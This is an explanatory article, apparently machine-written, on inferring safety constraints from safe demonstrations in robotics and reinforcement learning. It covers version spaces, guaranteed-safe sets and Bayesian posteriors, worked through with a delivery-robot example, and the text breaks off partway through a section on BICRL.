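# Uncertainty about constraints learned from demonstrations, and planning safely under it

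## What safe demonstrations do and do not show

Constraint inference means working out which actions are forbidden by watching someone who obeys the rules. It belongs to learning from demonstration, the branch of robotics and machine learning in which a program learns from recorded examples instead of hand-written instructions. Engineers use it because many rules are hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A human helper would take this for granted, so the robot's owner can easily forget to specify it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) or inverse constraint learning, and control engineers call their version constrained inverse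 optimal control.

Safe demonstrations rarely settle which constraints the demonstrator was following. A driver who never crosses a certain field may be obeying a prohibition, or may never have had a reason to go there. A program that learns from this driver and has to act somewhere new must treat the field as either allowed or forbidden, even though its data may fit both explanations equally well.

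### The formal setting

Most of this literature models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition model P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and usually a discount factor γ < 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

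A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds limits on cost. The version in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has cost functions c₁ to cₙ and thresholds ξ₁ to ξₙ. A policy is acceptable only if the expected discounted total of each cost, Jⱼ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)], is at most ξⱼ. This constraint is cumulative, like a cap on a factory's yearly emissions. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a positive threshold lets the agent enter a very costly state if the chance of getting there is small enough. If costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, the constraint becomes hard, meaning the agent may never do anything that carries a cost.

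A hard constraint forbids a set of state-action pairs. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) illustrates this with a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². An observer who has only the general model sees that the car never exceeds these limits and has to work out why.

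To do so, the observer needs some idea of what the driver wants. The nominal reward is the task reward that the learner assumes the demonstrator is pursuing, apart from the unknown constraint. It might favor reaching the goal quickly or using little energy. The learner can sometimes estimate it from data. Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking through an empty space, learned a reward from those walks, and then used later walks to detect an obstacle that had since appeared. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory from someone who respects the constraint while pursuing the nominal reward, and how well they pursue it matters a great deal.

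A learner could also treat a prohibition as a penalty in the reward, but a penalty behaves differently from a constraint in new situations. Liu and colleagues describe a map where the shortest path, worth 10, runs through a certain state, and the second shortest, worth 9, avoids it. The expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by giving it a penalty slightly larger than 1, say 1.1. If the reward changes so that the detour is worth only 8.8, a learner with the constraint still takes the detour, but one with the penalty values the short path at 8.9 and enters the state.

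### Visited, declined and unprofitable options

Under hard constraints, every state that a safe demonstrator visits is permitted. This is the most robust inference in the field because it requires no knowledge of what the demonstrator wanted or how competently they pursued it. Cumulative constraints weaken it, because a visit to a state then shows only that the demonstrator's policy as a whole kept its expected cost within the limit ξ. However, if two policies each have an expected cost of at most ξ, then choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, also has an expected cost of at most ξ. Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that every mixture of safe demonstrated policies is safe.

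A learner that sees only permitted states can infer that something is forbidden only from the options the demonstrator passed up. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if a demonstrator took the best permitted route, then any better route that respects the known rules must break an unknown one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a version for partial detours. Suppose a detour leaves the expert's trajectory at some point and, followed by the best permitted continuation, would have a higher total reward. If every step of the detour were permitted, the detour and its continuation would form a permitted trajectory better than the expert's. But the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one, so at least one step of the detour is forbidden.

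A declined route of twenty cells shows only that at least one of the cells is forbidden, not which. Chou and colleagues narrow this down where they can by changing a demonstration at a single point. If the altered trajectory has a lower cost, the one new state must be forbidden. The system's dynamics and the cost function do not always allow so small a change.

The argument also needs two premises that the argument from visited states does not. The first is that the learner knows the reward. Without it, the learner cannot tell which declined options would have earned more reward. Lindner and colleagues show how little can then be inferred: for any policy outside the mixtures of demonstrated ones, there exist rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy is forbidden. The second premise is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, since a demonstrator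 may simply overlook a short cut that is allowed. Chou and colleagues account for this by assuming that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the best one. Only alternatives costing less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are then certain to be unsafe, so a large δ leaves very little to learn from. For people steering a car in a simulator, Chou and colleagues instead treated alternatives costing less than 90 per cent of the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and let the probability fall linearly to zero as the cost rose to 100 per cent. A route with a cost 5 per cent lower than the human's therefore counted as unsafe with probability one half.

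The inference can be useful even when these premises do not hold exactly. Zhang and colleagues perturb an expert's control inputs, predict the outcome with a learned model of the dynamics, and treat as forbidden whatever appears to outperform the expert. Their proof rests on sufficient conditions that they do not expect to hold exactly in practice. On five simulated robots, the learned constraints still cut average violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with an earlier method that had more data, including trajectories that might break the rules. The method needs a known reward, which they name as a limitation.

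Demonstrations don't show whether most of a typical state space is safe, because the demonstrator had nothing to gain by going there. Someone in a hurry stays out of a swamp whether or not a sign forbids it. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise using an action's reward advantage, which is how much more total reward the agent would collect by taking that action now and then following the expert than by following the expert throughout. They sort all state-action pairs into those the expert uses, those the expert never uses although their advantage is positive, and those the expert never uses and whose advantage is zero or negative. They call the last group "non-critical" and accept only cost functions that give these pairs no more cost than the expert's own behaviour. They do this because they want to find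 the smallest constraint that explains the expert. The demonstrations give no reason to think the non-critical pairs are safe.

The task determines how much of the environment the demonstrator has no reason to enter. When the demonstrator minimises path length, as in many of the experiments by Chou and colleagues, a straight stretch of path reveals nothing about the ground on either side, because no detour could be shorter. A demonstrator with a different destination might have reason to cross that ground, so Kim and colleagues collect demonstrations of many tasks in one environment.

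### Why there is no single answer

Chou and colleagues counted the possible constraints on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden U-shaped obstacle, where the demonstrator takes the shortest permitted path between two points. Any subset of the 25 cells could be the forbidden set, so there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, hypotheses, and each demonstration rules some of them out.

| Number of demonstrations | Hypotheses left, using visited cells only | Hypotheses left, using declined shorter paths as well |
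|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The declined paths account for most of the eliminated hypotheses, but three hypotheses remain. These disagree about two cells, and no choice of start and goal on this grid produces a declined shorter path that runs through only one of those cells, so more demonstrations by the same kind of demonstrator would still leave three. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint can be unique, up to scaling, but their proof requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs. None of these policies can be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must prevent each one from earning more. On a 5 × 5 grid with eight moves per cell, that would mean about 200 policies.

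*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different ambiguity. For a car driving through a forest, the true constraint is the set of places where there is a tree. A larger set, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube, contains all the positions and speeds from which the car can no longer avoid a crash. The drivers who never hit a tree are exactly those who never enter the tube, so the two prohibitions allow the same policies, and no amount of safe driving in that car can distinguish them. But the tube, unlike the trees, depends on the car's brakes and steering, so a constraint learned from a sluggish car will keep a nimble one out of positions from which it could easily swerve to safety.

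If the reward is uncertain too, there are even more candidates, because many pairs of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the usual response, which is to assume that the learner observes the rewards and to look for the minimal constraint that best explains the data. This yields one answer, as in the early method of Scobee and Sastry, which picks the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. However, the output shows a cell that a demonstrator walked across and a cell that no demonstrator had reason to enter as equally permitted. In the grid world above, an algorithm of this kind would report one of the three remaining obstacles, and a user could not tell that the other two fitted equally well. The alternative is to keep all the candidates, either as a set (the version space, meaning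 all the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out) or as a Bayesian posterior, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

### Over-restriction and violation

A learner that commits to the wrong hypothesis can make two kinds of error. It can treat something permitted as forbidden, which is over-restriction, or do something forbidden, which is a violation. These errors resemble the false positives and false negatives that Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) count in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* when they compare the obstacle a robot arm has inferred with the real one. The difference is that a mistaken belief that a region is safe becomes a violation only when the robot acts on it.

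Kim and colleagues argue that learning constraints from a single task tends to produce constraints that are too restrictive. Many algorithms train an imitator that keeps some randomness in its behaviour, so it occasionally visits every reachable state. A second component then looks for a constraint that separates the imitator from the expert, and forbidding every state the expert did not visit does this very well. The resulting constraint does little harm in the original task but a lot in a new one, where the good routes may pass through forbidden states. A preference for minimal constraints has the opposite effect, making violations more likely in states the expert did not demonstrate.

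A single score can hide which kind of error a system makes. Zhang and colleagues tested several learners in simulated mazes and reported both how often each reached the goal and how much of its time it spent in forbidden territory. In one maze, the imitation learner IQ-Learn spent only 0.1 per cent of its time in forbidden territory but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. The constraint learner ICSDICE reached the goal from about 18 of the 20 but spent 20 per cent of its time in forbidden territory. Ranked on violations alone, IQ-Learn would have been far ahead. Its failures are not over-restriction in the strict sense, because it has no explicit constraint.

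### A robot and a closed corridor

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates these points. A delivery robot watches people carry parcels across a building with three routes. The courtyard route is worth 10 and passes through two cells, a1 and a2. The corridor is worth 8. The third route is worth 6 and passes through a basement cell, c. Every demonstration uses the corridor. The robot knows these values and is uncertain only about which of a1, a2 and c are forbidden. Each cell may be forbidden or allowed independently of the others, which gives eight constraint hypotheses.

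Then the corridor closes and the robot gets a new task. It can take a path that goes through a1 but not a2, worth 9, or a path through c, worth 7, or it can wait, which is always permitted and worth 0. If it knew the true constraint, the choice would be easy:

| Forbidden cells | Best permitted choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | path through a1 | 9 |
| a1 | path through c | 7 |
| a2 | path through a1 | 9 |
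| c | path through a1 | 9 |
| a1 and a2 | path through c | 7 |
| a1 and c | wait | 0 |
| a2 and c | path through a1 | 9 |
| a1, a2 and c | wait | 0 |

The demonstrations show that the corridor is permitted, but that no longer helps. People consistently passed up the more valuable courtyard, so if they knew the values and chose well, at least one of the courtyard cells a1 and a2 is forbidden. Only a1 matters for the new task. Nobody entered the basement either, but nobody had a reason to while the corridor was open. The most valuable path therefore runs through a cell with some evidence against it, and the next best runs through a cell with almost no evidence either way. Waiting cannot break a rule, but it needlessly gives up 7 or 9 if either path is permitted.

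## Keeping every constraint the demonstrations allow

A learner can keep every constraint that fits the demonstrations and act on what they have in common, rather than guess which one is right. The idea comes from version spaces, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed in the late 1970s for learning concepts from examples. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of all answers it can consider, and removes each hypothesis that contradicts an example. The remaining hypotheses form the version space. There are usually far too many to list, so Mitchell's method stores only the most specific and the most general ones. Every hypothesis between these two boundaries also fits the examples.

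For constraints, the boundaries are the most restrictive and the most permissive hypotheses that survive the demonstrations. Suppose the hypothesis class contains every possible set of forbidden cells on a map. A visited cell rules out every hypothesis that forbids it, and a better route that the demonstrator declined rules out every hypothesis that permits the whole route. The most restrictive survivor then forbids every cell that no demonstration visited. This blocks all the declined routes, because each contains a truly forbidden cell, which no safe demonstrator would have visited. The most permissive survivors forbid just enough cells to block the declined routes. There can be several, because different sets of cells can block the same routes.

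### Finding the forbidden cells

In 2018, Chou and colleagues applied this idea to robots moving through continuous space. Their method needs the demonstrations, the cost function the demonstrator was minimising, and a model of how the robot moves, including the limits on its controls.

The first step is to generate trajectories that the demonstrator could have taken at a lower cost. There are infinitely many, so the method samples them with a technique called hit-and-run, which treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. The trajectories that cost less than the demonstration, obey the robot's dynamics and connect the same start and goal form a region of this space. The sampler starts somewhere in the region, picks a random direction, jumps a random distance without leaving the region, and repeats. After enough jumps, the samples are spread evenly over the region. If the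 dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid and a quadratic equation gives the longest possible jump. For other systems, the sampler has to find a suitable jump length by trial and error. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) report that sampling on a laptop took 11.5 minutes for a robot that can move in any direction and two hours for a simulated car with a limited turning rate.

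The second step divides the map into G cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The data then become simple inequalities:

- For each demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0.
- For each cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

Software called an integer-programming solver searches for whole-number values that satisfy all of these inequalities. Each solution is one hypothesis that the demonstrations do not rule out.

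The third step finds the cells that all the solutions forbid, without listing the solutions. For each unvisited cell, the method adds the requirement that the cell is permitted and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, all the original solutions forbid that cell. This takes at most G runs, which can happen in parallel.

A lower-cost trajectory through twenty cells of unknown status rules out only about one hypothesis in a million, while one through a single such cell can rule out half of them. The sampler therefore changes only short stretches of a demonstration where it can. This works when lowering the cost of one stretch also lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, as it does for costs that add up over time.

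### What all the survivors agree on

The guaranteed-safe set contains the states that every hypothesis in the version space permits. The guaranteed-unsafe set contains the states that every hypothesis forbids. Both are intersections. If V is the version space and A(h) is the set of states that hypothesis h forbids, then

- guaranteed-unsafe set = ⋂ A(h) over all h in V
- guaranteed-safe set = ⋂ (complement of A(h)) over all h in V

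The learner is unsure about all other states. On the 5 × 5 grid from the previous section, the cells visited in four demonstrations left 256 hypotheses. Since 256 is 2⁸, the demonstrations had visited all but eight of the 25 cells, so 17 cells were guaranteed safe. The declined paths then reduced the hypotheses to three, which all forbid six of the unvisited cells and disagree about the other two. Declined paths can never add a cell to the guaranteed-safe set on a grid like this, because the hypothesis that forbids every unvisited cell always survives.

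The guarantee on these sets holds because the learner never eliminates the true constraint. That constraint permits everything the demonstrators did and blocks every route that would have been better for them, so it always stays in the version space, and anything all the remaining hypotheses agree on is true of it too. This argument assumes that the true constraint is in the hypothesis class and that every trajectory the learner has labelled unsafe really is unsafe. If either assumption fails, the learner may eliminate the true constraint and still have many hypotheses left, with no sign of the error.

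There is also a limit on what any number of demonstrations can teach. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the guaranteed-unsafe set on a grid lies within Δx of the edge of the true forbidden area. To conclude that a particular state makes a trajectory unsafe, the learner must already know that all the other states on it are safe. The state just before the unsafe one is therefore safe, so the unsafe state is at most one step inside the forbidden area. For a robot that moves half a metre per step, only the outer half metre of a pond can ever be guaranteed unsafe. Knowing that whole strip would be enough to keep the same robot out, since it cannot reach the middle without landing in the strip. However, the learner often cannot identify all of it, especially along long straight edges when the demonstrator minimises path length.

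The guarantee becomes weaker when the learner turns continuous motion into cells. A cell may contain both permitted and forbidden ground. The learner may also check a sampled trajectory at too few moments to catch its entry into the forbidden area, and so attribute the violation to a different cell. The 2019 journal article by Chou and colleagues bounds the resulting error. In the simulated car experiment, the bound allowed the guaranteed-unsafe set to extend 8.2 units beyond the true one, on a map about 8 units wide, so the bound ruled out almost nothing. The actual error was much smaller. The learner wrongly marked two permitted blocks as forbidden, and another demonstration that crosses them would correct this over-restriction.

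### Assuming a shape

A grid needs a cell for every combination of values. With ten divisions per dimension, a constraint on the six-dimensional position and orientation of a robot's hand would need a million cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) avoids the grid by assuming that the constraint has a known type of shape, such as a box, with unknown parameters θ. The solver searches for values of θ that permit every demonstrated state and forbid at least one state on each lower-cost trajectory.

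A planner can check any state by solving the problem twice, once requiring that the state be forbidden and once requiring that it be permitted. The state is guaranteed safe if the first version has no solution, guaranteed unsafe if the second has none, and uncertain otherwise. Checking a continuous space one point at a time would never finish, so a further program finds the largest cube around a point in which every state has the same guarantee as that point.

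Assuming a shape also lets the learner conclude that unvisited states are safe. Suppose the forbidden zone is a single interval on a line. Demonstrators stood at 2 and 8, and a declined route shows that 4 or 6 is forbidden. The interval must contain 4 or 6 without reaching 2 or 8, so everything below 2 and above 8 is guaranteed safe, including 100. On a grid, the same data would not show whether 100 is safe.

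The extra reach is reliable only if the assumption holds. If there are two forbidden intervals, the second could contain 100. A mistake about the demonstrator can be just as harmful. If people passed up the route through 4 and 6 by oversight and the only forbidden interval runs from 90 to 110, the learner will still declare 100 safe. A wrongly labelled route can only make the learner too restrictive on a grid, where it counts only visited cells as safe, but can lead to a violation once the learner assumes a shape.

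When the constraint's shape is unknown, Chou and colleagues build it from boxes, starting with one and adding more until some arrangement fits the data. They prove that the guarantees hold if the learner uses at least as many boxes as are needed to represent the true constraint. With too few boxes, neither set is reliable, although each box the learner finds overlaps the true forbidden area. No one can tell from the data how many boxes are enough, because there may always be a forbidden area that no demonstration came near.

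Using a generous number of boxes restores the guarantee but can shrink the guaranteed-safe set back to the visited states. If boxes can be arbitrarily small, one spare box can cover any unvisited point without touching a demonstrated state. For each unvisited point, some hypothesis consistent with the demonstrations therefore forbids it. Useful extrapolation requires outside knowledge of how complicated the constraint can be.

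### How well it works in experiments

Chou and colleagues tested the parametric method on several simulated tasks.

| Task | Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | U-shaped obstacle, number of boxes unknown | 6 | Fitted obstacle exact, but parts of the U not guaranteed unsafe |
| Seven-joint arm, computed demonstrations | Permitted box of hand positions and angles, 6 dimensions | 7 | All guaranteed labels correct, nearly complete recovery |
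| Seven-joint arm, steered by a person in virtual reality | Same kind of constraint | 5 | Slightly too restrictive |
| Quadrotor drone | Permitted box of rotation speeds, 3 dimensions | 2 | Exact recovery |
| Arm pushing a block | Forbidden box for the block, 2 dimensions | 2 | All guaranteed labels correct, close match |

The method needs so few demonstrations for the arm and the drone because the permitted set is a box. If two hand positions are permitted, so is every position in the smallest box that contains both. The researchers also chose informative demonstrations. With random ones, the method still learned the U-shaped obstacle but needed more demonstrations.

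For the U-shaped obstacle, two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations but too few to avoid covering some permitted ground. The third demonstration made a third box necessary, and the errors disappeared. The guaranteed sets then covered less of the map, because three boxes can fit the data in more ways than two. A diagonal bar, which no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce exactly, needed 3 boxes after one demonstration, 5 after two, and 6 after three or four.

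Chou and colleagues compared their method with a neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories. The network was less accurate on the arm and the drone, and its accuracy sometimes went up and down as demonstrations were added. They attribute this to the network settling on one constraint that fits approximately, while their method uses all the constraints that fit exactly. On the diagonal bar, where the box assumption was wrong, the network did about as well as their method.

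Assuming a shape also saves computation. In the journal article's test with a U-shaped obstacle, the grid method used 300,000 trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations and took three minutes to recover the constraint, while the parametric method used 125 and took 27 seconds. Recovering the arm's six-dimensional constraint took 1.2 seconds, not counting sampling.

### Using only small changes to the route

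Sampling lower-cost trajectories has two drawbacks. The integer program grows with every trajectory, and the demonstrations have to be close to globally optimal. People often find a route that is only locally optimal: no small change would improve it, but a very different route may have a lower cost and still satisfy the constraints.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), by the same group, replaces the sampled trajectories with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution to a constrained problem must satisfy under mild technical assumptions. If moving slightly to the left would have lowered the cost and the demonstrator did not do it, a constraint must have prevented it.

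Each constraint gets a number called a multiplier, which measures how strongly it holds the solution back. As *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) summarises them, the KKT conditions require that:

- the demonstration obeys all the constraints;
- a multiplier is zero unless its constraint is tight, meaning that the demonstration is right at the limit;
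- no small change that the constraints allow would lower the cost.

For example, a cart on a track tries to get as close as possible to position 10, so its cost at position x is (x − 10)². The cart may not go past a limit θ, which the learner does not know. The cart stops at 4. The KKT conditions require 2(x − 10) + λ = 0, where the multiplier λ cannot be negative. At x = 4 this gives λ = 12. Because λ is not zero, the constraint must be tight, so θ must be 4. The learner finds the limit from this single stop, without sampling alternatives.

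The conditions can also allow for some uncertainty about the cost. Suppose the learner knows only that the cart's target is somewhere between 5 and 10. The multiplier is positive for every target in this range, so θ is still 4. But if the target might have been 4, the cart may have stopped because it had arrived. θ could then be anything from 4 upwards, and the learner knows only that the track up to 4 is safe. Lindner and colleagues showed that a learner can rule out almost nothing when the rewards are completely unknown. It can rule out much more when the cost belongs to a limited family, as long as no cost in that family would have led to the same behaviour without a constraint.

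The 2020 method gives these conditions to a solver, which searches for constraint parameters, cost parameters and multipliers that jointly satisfy them. The definitions of the guaranteed sets stay the same, except that a constraint is now kept if it satisfies the conditions with at least one admissible cost. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) extends constraint learning from locally optimal data to cover systems with random disturbances. Its demonstrations are repeated runs of one controller from the same starting point, each with different noise.

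### When no useful route is guaranteed safe

The delivery robot shows what it costs to act only on guarantees. Suppose that the people carrying parcels always take the best permitted route. Since they passed up the courtyard, a1, a2 or both must be forbidden. This strikes out two of the eight hypotheses, the one that forbids nothing and the one that forbids only the basement cell c. Six survive:

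| Forbidden cells | Path through a1, worth 9 | Path through c, worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | forbidden | permitted |
| a2 | permitted | permitted |
| a1 and a2 | forbidden | permitted |
| a1 and c | forbidden | forbidden |
| a2 and c | permitted | forbidden |
| a1, a2 and c | forbidden | forbidden |

Four of the six hypotheses forbid a1 and three forbid c, so neither new path is guaranteed safe. None of the three cells is guaranteed unsafe either. A robot that requires a guarantee has to wait and earns 0, although under four of the six hypotheses it could have earned 7 or 9 without breaking a rule. The version space gives it no reason to prefer one path to the other, because a count such as four out of six doesn't measure how likely each hypothesis is.

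The robot could start moving if it considered fewer hypotheses. If it assumed that at most one cell in the building is forbidden, only two hypotheses would fit the demonstrations, one forbidding a1 and the other a2. Both permit c, so the basement path would be guaranteed safe under that assumption, and the robot would earn 7. But if a1 and c were both forbidden, the robot would break a rule despite the guarantee. It could not detect the mistake from the demonstrations, because they fit the narrower set of hypotheses.

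Guaranteed-safe sets on real maps tend to be small for the same reason. Without an assumption about the constraint's shape, they contain only the states that demonstrators visited, which usually form thin tracks through a large space. If two tracks cross, a robot can switch between them at the crossing if it can make the turn. If they never meet, every route between them passes through states forbidden by some hypothesis consistent with the demonstrations. A start or goal away from the tracks has the same problem, so a robot may know many safe states and still have no guaranteed-safe route to its destination. More demonstrations of the same task add little because they mostly repeat the same tracks. To leave the tracks, the robot must accept some risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, presents a planner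 that uses a belief over the constraints consistent with the demonstrations to weigh performance against the chance of a violation.

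## Bayesian posteriors over constraints

A Bayesian learner can rank the six hypotheses that survive in the closed-corridor example by probability. It begins with a prior, which assigns each constraint hypothesis a probability before any demonstrations, and ends with a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis afterwards. If h is a hypothesis and D is the set of demonstrations, Bayes' rule connects the two:

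P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D)

The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability that the demonstrators would have behaved as they did if h were the true constraint. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

### The noisy demonstrator

The likelihood requires a model of how demonstrators choose. If they always take the best permitted route, and there is only one best route, each hypothesis makes the observed behaviour either certain or impossible. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the version space. Most Bayesian methods assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator instead, who chooses better options more often but not always. For a trajectory τ with total nominal reward R(τ),

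- P(τ | h) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z(h) if h permits every step of τ, and 0 otherwise;
- Z(h) = the sum of exp(β R(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′ that h permits.

The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes close to always choosing the best one. The value of β only has meaning relative to the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

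In this formula, the constraint gives probability zero to any demonstration it forbids and changes Z(h). As Liu and colleagues point out, the numerator is the same for every hypothesis that permits the demonstrations. Such a hypothesis therefore fits better the more trajectories it forbids, because a demonstrator with fewer alternatives is more likely to have taken the observed route. Maximizing the likelihood alone leads to a constraint that forbids everything nobody visited. Maximum-likelihood methods counter this by subtracting a penalty for each prohibition. In a Bayesian method, the prior does this. If every extra prohibition makes a hypothesis less probable by the same factor, the effect is to subtract a fixed penalty per prohibition from the log-likelihood.

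### The delivery robot after three trips and after twenty

Suppose the people carrying parcels are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and each of the robot's eight hypotheses has a prior probability of 1/8. The courtyard is worth 10, the corridor 8 and the basement 6, so when all three are open, people choose them in the ratio e² : 1 : e⁻², or about 7.39 : 1 : 0.135. The probability that a person takes the corridor on a given trip depends on which other routes are open.

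| Forbidden cells | Open routes | Probability of the corridor, one trip | Three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all three | 0.117 | 0.0016 |
| c only | courtyard, corridor | 0.119 | 0.0017 |
| a1, a2 or both (three hypotheses) | corridor, basement | 0.881 | 0.683 each |
| a1, a2 or both, and also c (three hypotheses) | corridor | 1 | 1 each |

Because the prior is uniform, the posterior is proportional to the last column. Its entries add up to 0.0016 + 0.0017 + 3 × 0.683 + 3 = 5.053. The hypotheses that forbid c contribute 3.0017 of this, so the probability that c is forbidden is about 0.59. The four that forbid a1 contribute 2 × 0.683 + 2 = 3.366, which gives about 0.67. The same calculation for other numbers of trips gives:

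| Corridor trips observed | c forbidden | a1 forbidden | Courtyard fully permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | practically 0 |

The robot becomes fairly sure that the basement is forbidden, even though no demonstrator ever took a worse route to avoid it. Under the model, people sometimes make mistakes, and using the basement would have been one, so the lack of basement trips is evidence that it is forbidden. With the courtyard closed and the basement open, these demonstrators would use the basement on about 12 per cent of trips. Three trips without a visit would be unremarkable, but twenty would happen only about 8 per cent of the time, whereas they would be certain if the basement were forbidden. Once the robot has all but ruled out an open courtyard, each further corridor trip multiplies the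 odds that the basement is forbidden by 1 + e⁻², or about 1.135.

The extra trips barely change the probability that a1 is forbidden. Forbidding a1, a2 or both closes the courtyard, so a demonstrator behaves in exactly the same way in all three cases. However many corridor trips we observe, the three explanations keep the proportions they had in the prior. Two of the three include a1, which is where the figure of two thirds comes from.

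The prior's effect therefore fades with more trips for c but persists for a1. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.1 that each cell is forbidden, its estimate for c would be 0.14 after three trips and 0.58 after twenty, and would approach 1 with more trips. Its estimate for a1 would settle at 0.53.

How much evidence each trip gives depends on β multiplied by the difference in reward between the routes. As β rises, repeatedly declining a better route becomes stronger evidence of a prohibition, while never using a worse route becomes weaker evidence. At β = 3, twenty trips would raise the probability for c only from 0.50 to 0.51, because hardly anyone would take the basement route even by mistake. The same would happen at β = 1 if that route were worth 2 instead of 6. A robot with the wrong β can therefore become confident about a cell it has almost no evidence about.

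In the new task, observing more trips changes which of the two paths is more likely to be permitted. After three trips, the basement path is permitted with probability 0.41 and the path through a1 with probability 0.33. From the sixth trip on, the path through a1 is more likely to be permitted, although the additional trips provide no new information about a1.

### Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning

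A table can list the posterior over eight hypotheses, but not over the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of forbidden cells in a map with 100 cells. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the posterior by sampling. Their method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), gives every state a binary variable, as the integer program in the previous section does for every cell. Each hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to every state and sets a penalty for breaking the constraint. BICRL infers the assignment and the penalty jointly, taking the nominal reward as known.

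The penalty comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where a standard method includes the constraint in the reward, multiplied by a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and solves the resulting unconstrained problem. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, interpret this multiplier as the average penalty an agent incurs for a violation. A finite penalty makes a demonstration that crosses a forbidden state improbable instead of impossible, so one careless step does not rule out the true constraint.

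BICRL draws its samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that wander through a space of hypotheses and spend time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. A basic version works as follows:

1. Start from an arbitrary hypothesis.
2. Propose a small change, such as switching one cell between forbidden and permitted or nudging the penalty.
3. Compute prior times likelihood for the proposal and for the current hypothesis.
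4. Move to the proposal if its value is at least as high. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current hypothesis and go back to step 2.

After enough steps, the share of recorded hypotheses that forbid a given cell approximates the posterior probability that the cell is forbidden. The sampler doesn't have to compute P(D), because it cancels in the ratio. Z(h) remains, and computing it takes a lot of computation because each proposal permits a different set of trajectories and so has its own Z. Even a grid with four moves per step and trajectories of twenty steps has about 10¹² action sequences, far too many to add up one at a time for every proposal.

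The way around the long sum is to solve a planning problem. For each candidate constraint, the learner works backwards from the end of the task and computes two quantities for every state, here with β = 1 and a hard prohibition:

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of V at the next state;
- V(s) = the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the permitted actions a.

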